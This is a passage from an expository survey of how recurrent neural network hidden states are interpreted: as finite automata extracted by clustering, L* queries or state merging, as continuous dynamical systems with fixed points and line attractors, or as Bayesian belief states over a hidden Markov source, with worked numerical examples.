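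This result is good for someone who wants to learn the language, but less impressive as a description of the network. If the network is wrong on 4.59 percent of the long strings and the automaton on 0.02 percent, the two must disagree on at least 4.57 percent of them. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to an internal representation that becomes less stable as strings get longer, and the automaton does not include that instability.

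### The Tomita languages

Most extraction studies use seven small languages that Tomita proposed in 1982. The state counts below leave out the dead state, from which no continuation of the string can be accepted.

| Language | Strings it contains | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 1 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 2 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s | 4 |
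| 4 | no three 0s in a row | 3 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these may be missing) | 4 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the grid with k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number $K$ of clusters. For each cluster and input symbol, they kept the most frequent transition. They trained ten networks per language, each from a different random initial vector, and tried every $K$ from 3 to 15, for 130 extractions per language. They counted an extraction as a success only if the automaton classified every test string correctly.

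All 130 extractions succeeded for language 1, but only half did for language 3. The average over the seven languages was 75 percent. Some of the failures were due to the design, since language 3 needs five states, including the dead state, and three or four clusters are too few. Once $K$ was large enough, the initial vector made little difference, which counts against Kolen's 1994 warning that extracted states may be products of how the observer divides up the space.

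Some languages also took more training than others. For language 3, the correct automaton could be extracted after ten passes through the training data, when the network itself classified only about 9 percent of 200-symbol strings correctly. Language 5 took about 800 passes, and no correct automaton appeared until the network had stopped making mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that flipping a single bit takes any string out of this language, so the network has to learn very fine differences.

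### Learning from queries and counterexamples

A grid or a value of $K$ fixes the number of cells before anyone knows which distinctions matter. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) start with a single cell and split cells only when the network's behaviour requires it.

Their method builds on L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton using two kinds of query. In a membership query, it submits a string and receives an answer about whether the string is in the language. In an equivalence query, it submits a whole automaton and receives either confirmation that the automaton is correct or a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies. Running the network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder to answer because the network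 has no list of states to compare with the proposed automaton.

For example, the two-unit ReLU network for parity described earlier accepts a string if its number of 1s is odd, and it reaches only three vectors: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). L\* first queries the empty string and the strings 0 and 1.

| String | Network's verdict | State in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| empty | reject | even |
| 0 | reject | even |
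| 1 | accept | odd |
| 10 | accept | odd |
| 11 | reject | even |

The verdict on 1 differs from the verdict on the empty string, so L\* gives 1 its own state and queries the extensions 10 and 11. Their verdicts match those of existing states, so L\* proposes the two-state automaton that changes state when it reads 1 and stays in the same state when it reads 0.

The method answers the equivalence query by building a second automaton from cells of vectors, as Omlin and Giles did, and following both automata in parallel. At first, all vectors share one cell.

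1. The initial vector (0, 0) corresponds to "even". Reading a 1 leads to (1, 0), which is in the same cell but corresponds to "odd" in the proposal. The network rejects the empty string and accepts 1, just as the proposal predicts, so the cell is too coarse. A split at $u = 0.5$ separates the two vectors.
2. From (1, 0), reading another 1 leads to (2, 1). This vector shares a cell with (1, 0), but the proposal is now back in "even". The network accepts 1 and rejects 11, so the cell is again at fault, and a split at $v = 0.5$ separates them.
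3. From (2, 1), a 0 leads to (0, 0) and a 1 leads to (1, 0), as the proposal predicts. No conflict is left. The three cells amount to two states, since two of them mean "even", and the method accepts the proposal.

(The real method draws its boundaries with a trained classifier, and its first split cuts along several units at once.)

If the network had classified the string differently from the proposed automaton, the string would have gone back to L\* as a counterexample. L\* would then have used an ending of that string to separate beginnings that it had wrongly treated as equivalent. This can't happen with a two-state language, because one state accepts and the other rejects, which already separates them.

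Every state in the final automaton is therefore based on strings that the network classifies differently. But Weiss and colleagues note that even when the two automata agree, the network may differ from both.

### What L\* found

*Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) describes a method that recovered the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita languages, from GRUs with 100 units per layer, in under two seconds. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav also trained six networks on each of 30 random languages whose automata had five or ten states. Where the networks had reached perfect test accuracy, the extracted automata agreed with them on all the sampled strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

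Imperfect networks gave much larger automata, evidently because their mistakes have no short description. LSTMs with 500 units learned the ten-state languages perfectly, and the extracted automata had ten states. LSTMs with 50 units reached only 91 percent accuracy. Their automata averaged 68 states and matched the networks on about 88 percent of long strings. The 30-second limit stopped most of these runs.

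On the same networks, the grid method produced automata with up to 100,000 states, and these automata often lacked a transition needed to process a long string. Clustering with k-means did about as well as L\* on GRUs trained on the five-state languages, but worse on LSTMs and on the ten-state languages.

The most useful results came from networks that seemed perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, L\* found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random testing for 400 seconds found no such error. However, the method did not produce a usable automaton for this network. After 178 seconds, its proposed automaton had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

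Another test used strings of letters and balanced parentheses. Each automaton that L\* proposed handled one more level of nesting than the last, up to eight. When counterexamples came from random strings instead, the automata reached only depth two or three, because a random string is very rarely balanced and an automaton that rejects nearly everything looks almost right. Near the end of the run on a GRU, L\* found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings.

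So extraction can be useful even when it doesn't produce a readable automaton, because it is a way to search for errors where the network's states conflict with a simple hypothesis.

### State merging

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) avoid equivalence queries by working from a fixed set of strings. They first build a tree with one state for each distinct prefix of these strings. For example, the strings 10 and 11 give states for the empty string, 1, 10 and 11. Each state stores whether the network accepts that prefix and the network's hidden vector after reading it. At this point the automaton only records the sample.

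They then merge two states if the network classifies both the same way and their vectors point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99). The merged state keeps the transitions of both. Merging a state with one of its ancestors in the tree creates a loop, which lets the automaton process strings of any length. They then minimize the automaton in the standard way.

For language 2, a similarity threshold of 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. The strict threshold left many redundant states, but minimization removed them. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses an even stricter condition, under which two strings share a state only if they lead to the same vector. This guarantees that every continuation also gives the same result for both strings.

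State merging used 300 strings of length 10 and recovered the exact automaton for languages 1 to 6 in all five runs, and for language 7 in three of five. Its average accuracy on language 7 was 99.6 percent, compared with 57 percent for k-means. Extraction needed fewer strings when training continued well after the network reached perfect accuracy, possibly because training itself merges states.

Merrill and Tsilivis, like Weiss and colleagues, score an automaton by which strings it accepts or rejects. This tests one half of faithfulness, prediction on new inputs. It doesn't show that moving the hidden vector from one cluster to another would change the network's later outputs as the automaton's transition table predicts.

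### From automata to programs

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python code without human help. They applied it to 62 tasks on lists of bits or integers, after leaving out tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly.

The system first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right. Even then the weights usually look random, partly because the same behaviour has many equivalent forms. If the update is $h_t = W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b$, then for any invertible matrix $A$ the changes

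$$h' = Ah, \quad W' = AWA^{-1}, \quad V' = AV, \quad b' = Ab$$

give a network with the same outputs, provided that the output function undoes $A$ again. Where the update has this form, the system chooses an $A$ that makes $W$ as nearly diagonal as possible, so that the units mix less. It also rounds weights that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.

Without simplification, the program for the sum of the last five numbers was a complicated set of equations with constants such as 190 and 480. The simplified program stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them.

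Next the system looks for discrete values in the hidden states. Sometimes the vectors form two, four or eight clusters, which it treats as one, two or three bits. Sometimes they lie on a regular lattice, which it treats as whole numbers. For example, in one dimension, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, the system searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the resulting tables.

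For binary addition, the vectors formed four clusters, which encode the output bit and the carry bit. The resulting program uses the usual method of adding column by column and carrying. Michaud and colleagues then used a program verifier to show that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still make errors on longer inputs.

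The system succeeded on 32 of the 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity put wrong whole numbers into a few entries of the table, so no simple formula fitted it. Other networks, such as those that output the most frequent number so far, used continuous quantities that the system could not represent.

The system handled running sums modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, even though automata for these tasks need only four to eight states. The networks were also deliberately small, with at most 81 hidden units, so the system would probably succeed less often on ordinary networks.

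More recent work often changes the network to suit the extraction. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* modifies the architecture and training so that clustering yields an accurate transducer, an automaton that writes an output string as it reads. This is a sensible way to get a good transducer, but it gives weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces.

### Finite precision makes the claim true but empty

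Computers store each unit's value in a limited number of bits, so every network that runs on a computer is a finite automaton. A hidden state of 50 units with 32 bits each has $2^{1600}$ possible values, or about $10^{481}$. A transition table with that many states would be too large to write out and would not explain the network. The claim that a network "contains an automaton" is interesting only if the automaton is small enough to read and still predicts what the network does.

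These two demands can conflict even in a tiny network. An exact automaton for the parity network whose running total of 1s sticks at 16,777,216 needs 16,777,217 states, one for each total from 0 to the limit. None can merge, because each reaches the limit after a different number of further 1s. For most purposes the two-state table is still the better description, as long as it comes with a statement of where it stops working.

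The type of network also matters. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) reviews results showing that at finite precision GRUs are equivalent in power to finite automata, while LSTMs can also simulate machines with counters. Weiss and colleagues report that Yellin and Weiss went beyond finite automata for bracket counting in 2021. According to their report, L\* proposes a sequence of automata that handle ever deeper nesting, and Yellin and Weiss generalized from this sequence to a grammar that covers all depths.

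### Why equivalence is hard to check

Recovering an automaton is of limited use if nobody can confirm that it matches the network. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can confirm such a match in general for ReLU networks that have unlimited precision and assign probabilities to strings.

The proof relies on an older result that such a network can simulate any computer program. For any program, one can therefore build a network with one unit that stays at 0 while the program runs and becomes 1 if it halts. As long as this unit is 0, the network gives a probability of one half to another letter "a" and one half to the end of the string. An automaton with a single state can assign these same probabilities at every step. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could also decide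 whether any program halts, which is impossible.

Comparing the network and the automaton only on strings up to a given length is still EXP-hard, which means that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A more modest problem is to decide whether their probabilities for some string up to that length differ by more than a chosen amount. This is NP-hard even for networks with finite precision, so an efficient general method is very unlikely. But the network used to prove NP-hardness has no memory, and the difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, so the result is weak evidence that recurrence itself causes the difficulty.

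These are all worst-case results about networks built for a proof, and a trained GRU may be much easier to check. Marzouk and de la Higuera also leave open whether the problem is decidable when an ordinary automaton is compared with the set of strings to which a network gives a probability above some threshold. In practice, researchers search for counterexamples, and failing to find one usually doesn't show that the automaton is right.

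### Networks trained on natural language

Extraction has so far succeeded mostly on tasks with a known automaton and two or three input symbols. Wang and colleagues note that for real-world data there may be no true automaton to recover. Large vocabularies are also a problem, since an automaton with 1,000 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50 million transitions. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata for very large or even infinite alphabets, though their evaluation also begins with the Tomita languages.

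A network that predicts the next word outputs probabilities, and two different beginnings of a text almost never lead to exactly the same ones. Under the strict definition of equivalence, nearly every beginning would need its own state. An extraction method must therefore ignore small differences, and it produces an approximate automaton whose size depends on the tolerance chosen.

Several groups have instead extracted weighted automata, which assign a number to each string. In Marzouk's definition, the state of a weighted automaton is a list of real numbers, and each input symbol multiplies this list by its own matrix, so the automaton is a linear recurrent network. It may be easier to analyse than the original network, but its state is still a point in a continuous space, so there is no finite list of states to read.

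## The view that the state is a continuous dynamical system

A recurrent network's update rule applies to every vector in a continuous space, and its equations do not divide that space into separate states. According to the dynamical view, researchers should therefore describe a network as a physicist describes a pendulum, by identifying the points where the state comes to rest, which of them attract or repel it, and the path it takes between them. Researchers can describe the network as a finite automaton only after they divide the space into cells, and there is more than one way to divide it.

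### One device and several automata

Take a state of one number that reads bits:

$$h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_t$$

From a starting state of 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1 give the states 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625, which are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.101 in binary. Each step shifts the old digits one place to the right and writes the new bit just after the point, so the state records the whole input with the latest bit first.

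What kind of automaton this is depends on where one cuts the range from 0 to 1.

| Cuts | Apparent machine |
|---|---|
| at 1/2 | two states, remembers the last bit |
| at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 | four states, remembers the last two bits |
| at 1/3 and 2/3 | three states, goes up one on a 1 and down one on a 0, stopping at the top and bottom |
| at 0.4 | two cells, but no fixed transition table |

Eight equal cells give a memory of three bits, sixteen give four, and each further doubling adds another bit, although the device only halves and adds. The three-cell machine is instead a small counter. With the cut at 0.4, the device looks random because states in the same cell can move to different cells on the same input. For example, 0.5 and 0.875 are both in the upper cell, but on a 0, 0.5 moves to 0.25, in the lower cell, and 0.875 moves to 0.4375, in the upper one.

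### Kolen's argument

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* raised two objections to the extraction methods of the early 1990s. One uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem's notion of equivalence, under which a cell of vectors counts as one state only if all of them give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. In some systems no cell, however small, meets this condition, because nearby states move apart exponentially while staying inside a bounded region. This behavior, called sensitivity to initial conditions, is one of the marks of chaos.

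Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units with no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. Kolen ran it from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step the points first fell on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. A smaller ball only delays this. If distances double at each step, a ball a thousand times smaller delays it by about ten steps. In an extraction method, the same cell would lead sometimes to A and sometimes to B, so a deterministic network would look like a machine that chooses at random.

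Kolen thinks clustering is safer in feedforward networks because each layer keeps neighbouring points together. A single recurrent update can also keep them together, but a recurrent network can run for any number of steps, so even slight stretching can eventually separate any two points.

The other objection concerns the choice of cells, and Kolen and Pollack (1993) give it in full in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*. Their example is a spinning wheel with a white dot on it. At regular intervals an observer writes "l" if the dot is left of a dividing line and "r" if it is to the right. The line cuts the circle in half, so each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Wheels of all speeds together produce a language of strings such as rrrlll and rrrrlll. No finite automaton can recognize this language, because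 it would have to count r's without limit. A machine with a stack (a pile of symbols that can grow as needed) can recognize it, so the language is context-free.

If the observer divides the circle into three regions, each turn gives r's, c's and l's in nearly equal numbers, and one stack is no longer enough to match all three runs. The language now belongs to a harder class, the context-sensitive languages, although the dot moves exactly as before and the wheel contains no stack. Kolen and Pollack get the same two results without pooling many wheels, using a single rotating point whose speed drifts chaotically. They conclude that computational complexity is not an intrinsic property of a physical system, since it also depends on how an observer measures the system.

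### How far the argument reaches

The wheel argument seems weaker for a trained network. No way of dividing the wheel into states is better than another because the wheel has no output, whereas a network has one, and Kolen's own definition of a state refers to outputs. If the output of the bit-shifting device is just the latest bit, the two-cell machine is correct and complete, and the finer machines record differences that never affect the output. If the output is the number $h_t$ itself, an exact automaton needs infinitely many states. But if errors below 0.01 are acceptable, the last seven bits are enough, because all the older bits together contribute less than 1/128.

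The dynamics can also determine where the boundaries between cells lie. In the single-neuron latch described earlier, positive values move towards one attractor and negative values towards the other, so the boundary is at 0 regardless of the observer. A boundary at 0.3 would separate states that soon become practically identical.

Some trained networks seem to work this way. The networks in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* learned only from short strings, yet they often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. That would be hard if their states drifted or spread apart.

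 It would be hard to do this with states that drifted or spread apart.

Kolen's argument is strong where a network keeps making finer distinctions and its later outputs depend on them. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, discuss networks in which trajectories that pass arbitrarily close to each other later produce different outputs. Extraction then yields a series of nondeterministic machines, one for each level of detail, and none is final. In practice, noise limits how fine the distinctions can get. Such a network makes mistakes more often as inputs get longer, whereas a computer that runs out of memory fails all at once.

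### Finding the fixed points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the dynamical view into a practical method. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. For a network that moves in steps, and with the input set to zero, the method goes like this:

1. Define a measure of speed, $q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(h, 0) - h \rVert^2$, which is zero exactly at the fixed points. Take many states that the network visits in normal use, and from each one adjust $h$ (the weights stay as they are) until $q$ is as small as possible.
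2. At each point found, compute the state Jacobian $J$. A small deviation $\delta$ from the point then changes approximately as $\delta_{t+1} = J\delta_t$.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of $J$. Each belongs to a direction in which a step simply multiplies the deviation by the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The deviation fades if $|\lambda|$ is below 1, lasts if it is close to 1, and grows if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues mean that it also rotates.
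4. Work out how trajectories get from one point to another.

Simply running the network would find the attractors but miss the saddles, which attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. Saddles often matter most for how a network switches. Sussillo and Barak also include slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero, because a state that takes 1,000 seconds to drift away is effectively fixed during a 30-second task.

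Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Each bit had its own input, which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and its own output, which had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between the attractors. To test whether the network used these saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle and eventually crossed to the other memory.

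An automaton with eight states describes the same network, so the two views agree here. Unlike the automaton's transition table, the fixed points also show how large a pulse must be to flip a bit and where the state goes if the pulse is too small.

Other tasks have no natural table. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions in which the state spirals outwards. The rotation speed given by the eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases, even though the state circled far from the fixed point.

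### Line attractors in sentiment networks

These tasks were deliberately simple. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify real reviews as positive or negative, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four types of network (LSTM, GRU, a simpler gated network and a plain one) on IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews, and single sentences from film reviews.

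The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Its hidden state has many units, but two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation over 1,000 test reviews. A search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve, which ran in the direction that the output layer uses. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

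This arrangement is a line attractor. The state falls quickly back to the line from the side, but along the line it stays wherever the last push left it. In the linear approximation around a fixed point, the effect of a word $x$ after $k$ more steps is

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\, \left(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x\right)$$

The matrix $J^{\text{inp}}$ gives the word's immediate effect on the state. For each eigenvalue $\lambda_a$, the vector $\ell_a$ determines how much of that effect enters the corresponding direction $r_a$, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the share that remains after $k$ more words. The slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two of roughly 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a time constant of 1,000 leaves 84 percent of a word's effect, and one of 100 leaves 17 percent.

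A word's position in the review therefore makes little difference along the slowest direction. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the network mostly counts positive and negative words. Neither a list of several hundred unit values nor a state table would have suggested this short description in ordinary language.

Researchers call this kind of arrangement a dynamical motif when it recurs in different networks or tasks. The line attractor appeared in all four types of network and on all three datasets, although one plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarizes an extension to more than two classes. With $N$ classes, the attractors form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three. The state's position on this simplex represents the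 evidence so far for each class.

### Counting by winding and unwinding

The language $a^n b^n$, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, is a harder case for automata. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 networks, each with only two hidden units, to predict the next letter in such strings, with $n$ up to 11. After the first b, a network can in principle predict every further letter, including the a that starts the next string. After two million inputs, four of the networks predicted correctly up to $n = 12$, and one of these up to $n = 18$.

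Wiles and Elman found units that oscillated, although they had expected to find one whose value rose with each a. While the network read a's, the state oscillated around a fixed point in smaller and smaller swings. When the b's began, it oscillated around another point in larger and larger swings, until it crossed the boundary at which the output changes to "a". They compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

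A simplified version has a single number $d$, the signed distance from the fixed point, which starts at 1. Each a multiplies $d$ by −0.5 and each b multiplies it by −2. After aaa, $d$ is −0.125, and three b's take it to 0.25, −0.5 and 1. If the output signals the end of the string whenever the size of $d$ is above 0.7 during the b's, it is right for every $n$. If training gives −1.9 instead of −2, the size of $d$ after $n$ a's and $n$ b's is $0.95^n$. This is 0.74 for $n = 6$ and 0.698 for $n = 7$, so the network counts correctly up to six and fails at seven.

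This example also shows why the dynamical description is better here. Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out that an automaton with 22 states can accept exactly the strings with $n$ from 0 to 10, but it gives no reason to expect the network to accept $n = 11$. A description in terms of a rate of shrinking and a rate of growth predicts both that the network will generalize to longer strings and roughly where it will stop. Wiles and Elman extended their best network to $n = 85$ by slightly adjusting the recurrent weights by hand.

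Rodriguez et al. (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, analysed such solutions further and described them as counters in phase space, the space of possible states. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extends the result to tasks that also require a network to copy and store a count.

Networks can solve the same task with different dynamics, however. Tonkes, Blair and Wiles, in *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, found three kinds of solution. One is the oscillation around an attractor and then a saddle. In another, the state moves towards one attractor and then a second without oscillating. In the third, one unit does all the counting and the other switches it between the two modes.

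Which solution a network finds depends on how it learns. Backpropagation through time succeeded in only 13 of 100 networks, typically by oscillation, and further training destroyed the solutions it found. Tonkes and colleagues then used a search that makes small random changes to the weights and keeps the improvements. It succeeded in 18 of 50 runs, and 11 of those networks had the kind of recurrent weights that always produced steady counting. So even a researcher who knows the task and has seen one network solve it has to examine each new network to learn how it does so.

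### Loops in networks that act

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied recurrent networks that choose actions, called recurrent policies. In one task, an agent finds its way through a 10 by 10 maze while seeing only the 3 by 3 squares around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start of the same maze but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it has learned. Other agents played video games. The researchers used several kinds of network, including plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, and trained some by gradients and others by random variation and selection.

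After an agent had adapted to its task, its hidden state went round a closed loop once per attempt. Li and colleagues started pairs of runs a tiny distance apart and found that the distance shrank on average in trained networks and grew in untrained ones. A loop that nearby trajectories approach in this way is called a limit cycle.

A loop is partly to be expected, because the agent repeats the same route and so receives repeating inputs. A network whose dynamics contract settles into a repeating sequence of states when its inputs repeat. Li and colleagues respond that the network must also choose the actions that produce those inputs. They started networks from 100,000 random states, fed them recorded inputs, and kept only the loops that reproduced the right actions. They found such loops in trained networks but not in random ones.

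Their intervention is stronger evidence. They first identified the directions in the hidden state that correlated best with the agent's route. When they set those directions to the values of the best loop and randomized everything else, the agent typically settled on the best route in about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomized only those directions, the advantage disappeared. This shows where the hidden state holds the information that guides the agent, but it doesn't explain how the network worked out the route. Li and colleagues studied only tasks that restart repeatedly, and they expect that other tasks may lead to fixed points or chaos instead.

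### What a simple portrait can miss

A curve or loop drawn in two or three dimensions may leave out part of the computation, because the state has hundreds of dimensions. The usual plots show the directions in which the state varies most, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most. In the three-bit network, the plot that clearly shows all eight memories does not show the input pulses, because they move the state in other directions.

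The same worry applies to the sentiment networks. Pure counting treats "not bad" as two separate words. On Yelp, a classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4 percent accuracy and the GRU 95.8 percent, so the GRU must have done something that the line attractor does not explain. (On the IMDB reviews, the simple classifier beat all four networks, so there was less to explain.) Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also report that their linear approximation was off by only about 10 percent on a single step, but that the errors built up over a whole review and made its classifications much worse than the network's.

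Defenders of the method can reply that the plots are only for display, since the search for fixed points and the eigenvalues use the full state. The missing part may then show up in directions that fade quickly. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) gives an example from a GRU trained on an artificial task, in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The network had a line attractor, as before. Near the states it reached after these two words, it also had short-lived directions whose decay matched how long each word was supposed to act. The researchers had set those durations, so they knew what to look for.

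A more demanding test is to run the description in place of the network. Sussillo and Barak did this with a 100-unit network that had to output the average of the last two input pulses. The network stored the two values as a position on a nearly flat sheet of slow points, which is easy to picture. They imitated the network by using the linear approximation at the nearest slow point at each moment. The imitation stored a new pulse accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but was less accurate at moving the previous pulse into second place, with an error of 0.074. It also needed 2,000 slow points, each with its own matrix, which made it far longer than the description a person could read.

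## The view that the state is a running belief about the future

In the sentiment networks, the position along the line attractor represented the evidence so far that a review was positive. The belief view is more general and holds that the hidden state of networks trained to predict should contain a belief state. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows how the source of the sequence works and reasons without error, would assign to the source's hidden conditions. The term doesn't imply that the network believes anything. If researchers know the source, they can calculate before training how the network's hidden states should be arranged.

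The argument for this view is strongest for recurrent networks. A network that predicts as well as possible must reach different hidden states after two histories that imply different futures. This is the Myhill–Nerode argument again, with probabilities in place of acceptance and rejection. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2001 result by Shalizi and Crutchfield to this effect, and adds that the claim is much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at the whole input.

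The argument shows that the hidden state must contain the information in the belief state, but not that this information must be in a form that is easy to read.

### Hidden Markov models and Bayes' rule

A hidden Markov model is a source of symbols that is always in one of a set of conditions. At each step it emits a symbol and either stays in its present condition or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the present condition. An observer sees the symbols but not the conditions.

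For each symbol $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ lists the probability that the source, if it is in condition $i$, emits $x$ and moves to condition $j$. Let the row vector $\eta$ hold the observer's current probabilities for the conditions. After the observer sees $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The numerator has one entry per condition, the probability that the source emitted $x$ and is now in that condition. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up these entries, so the denominator is the probability the observer gave to $x$ before seeing it. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

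Like a recurrent network's update, this rule computes a new state from the old state and the current input. In principle, a network could carry only $\eta$ as its hidden state.

### Two hidden conditions and infinitely many beliefs

Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, analyse a source with only two conditions, A and B. From A, it emits 0 and either stays in A or moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and returns to A, again with probability 1/2 each. With A listed first, the matrices are

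$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only B can emit a 1, and the source then returns to A. So after a 1 the observer is certain the source is in A, and the belief is (1, 0). A first 0 changes the belief to (1/2, 1/2). A second 0 gives (1/4, 1/2), and dividing by the sum, 3/4, gives (1/3, 2/3).

The general pattern follows from counting paths. During $n$ zeros after a 1, the source either stayed in A throughout or moved to B at one of the $n$ steps. Each of these $n+1$ paths has the same probability, $(1/2)^n$, and $n$ of them end in B. The belief is therefore

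$$\left(\frac{1}{n+1},\ \frac{n}{n+1}\right)$$

Since B emits a 1 half the time, the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is $n/(2(n+1))$.

| Zeros since the last 1 | Belief (A, B) | Chance of a 1 next | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 25% |
| 2 | (1/3, 2/3) | 1/3 | 18.75% |
| 3 | (1/4, 3/4) | 3/8 | 12.5% |
| 10 | (1/11, 10/11) | 5/11 | 0.27% |

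The chance of a 1 rises with every further 0 but never reaches 1/2. A finite automaton cannot reproduce this, because if it reads only 0s it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on its predictions repeat. The correct predictions never repeat, so this source needs infinitely many belief states even though it has only two hidden conditions.

This happens because a 0 emitted from A doesn't reveal whether the source stayed in A or moved to B. Sources with this kind of ambiguity are called nonunifilar, and predicting them exactly generically requires infinitely many states, according to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020).

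A truncated automaton comes very close, though. It has one state each for runs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 zeros, and a fifth state for all longer runs. The source spends about 19 percent of its time in that fifth state, where the best single prediction is 5/12 and the correct one lies between 0.4 and 0.5. An ideal observer's average loss on this source is about 0.678 bits per symbol, and the five-state automaton adds less than 0.0002 bits to that. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) similarly uses machines with one to five states to estimate this source's properties from data.

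A recurrent network can do the exact calculation with one number, the probability $b$ of condition B. The update is $b_t = 1/(2 - b_{t-1})$ on a 0 and $b_t = 0$ on a 1. This is also a simple dynamical system, in which $b$ moves gradually towards a fixed point at 1 during a run of zeros and returns to 0 on a 1. A small change in $b$ right after a 1 shrinks to $1/(n+1)^2$ of its size over $n$ zeros. After 20 zeros that is about 0.002, compared with 0.00007 for the single-neuron latch with a weight of 1.25. The exact solution is therefore graded, and gradients pass back through it fairly well.

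For this source, the three views describe the same thing at different levels of precision. The five states are probably the better choice for a readable table, but the belief is needed to explain why the network's vectors don't fall into five clean clusters.

### Looking for the belief in the activations

A belief over three conditions consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one condition, and the centre stands for complete uncertainty. The belief-state geometry of the source is the set of points that an ideal observer can reach.

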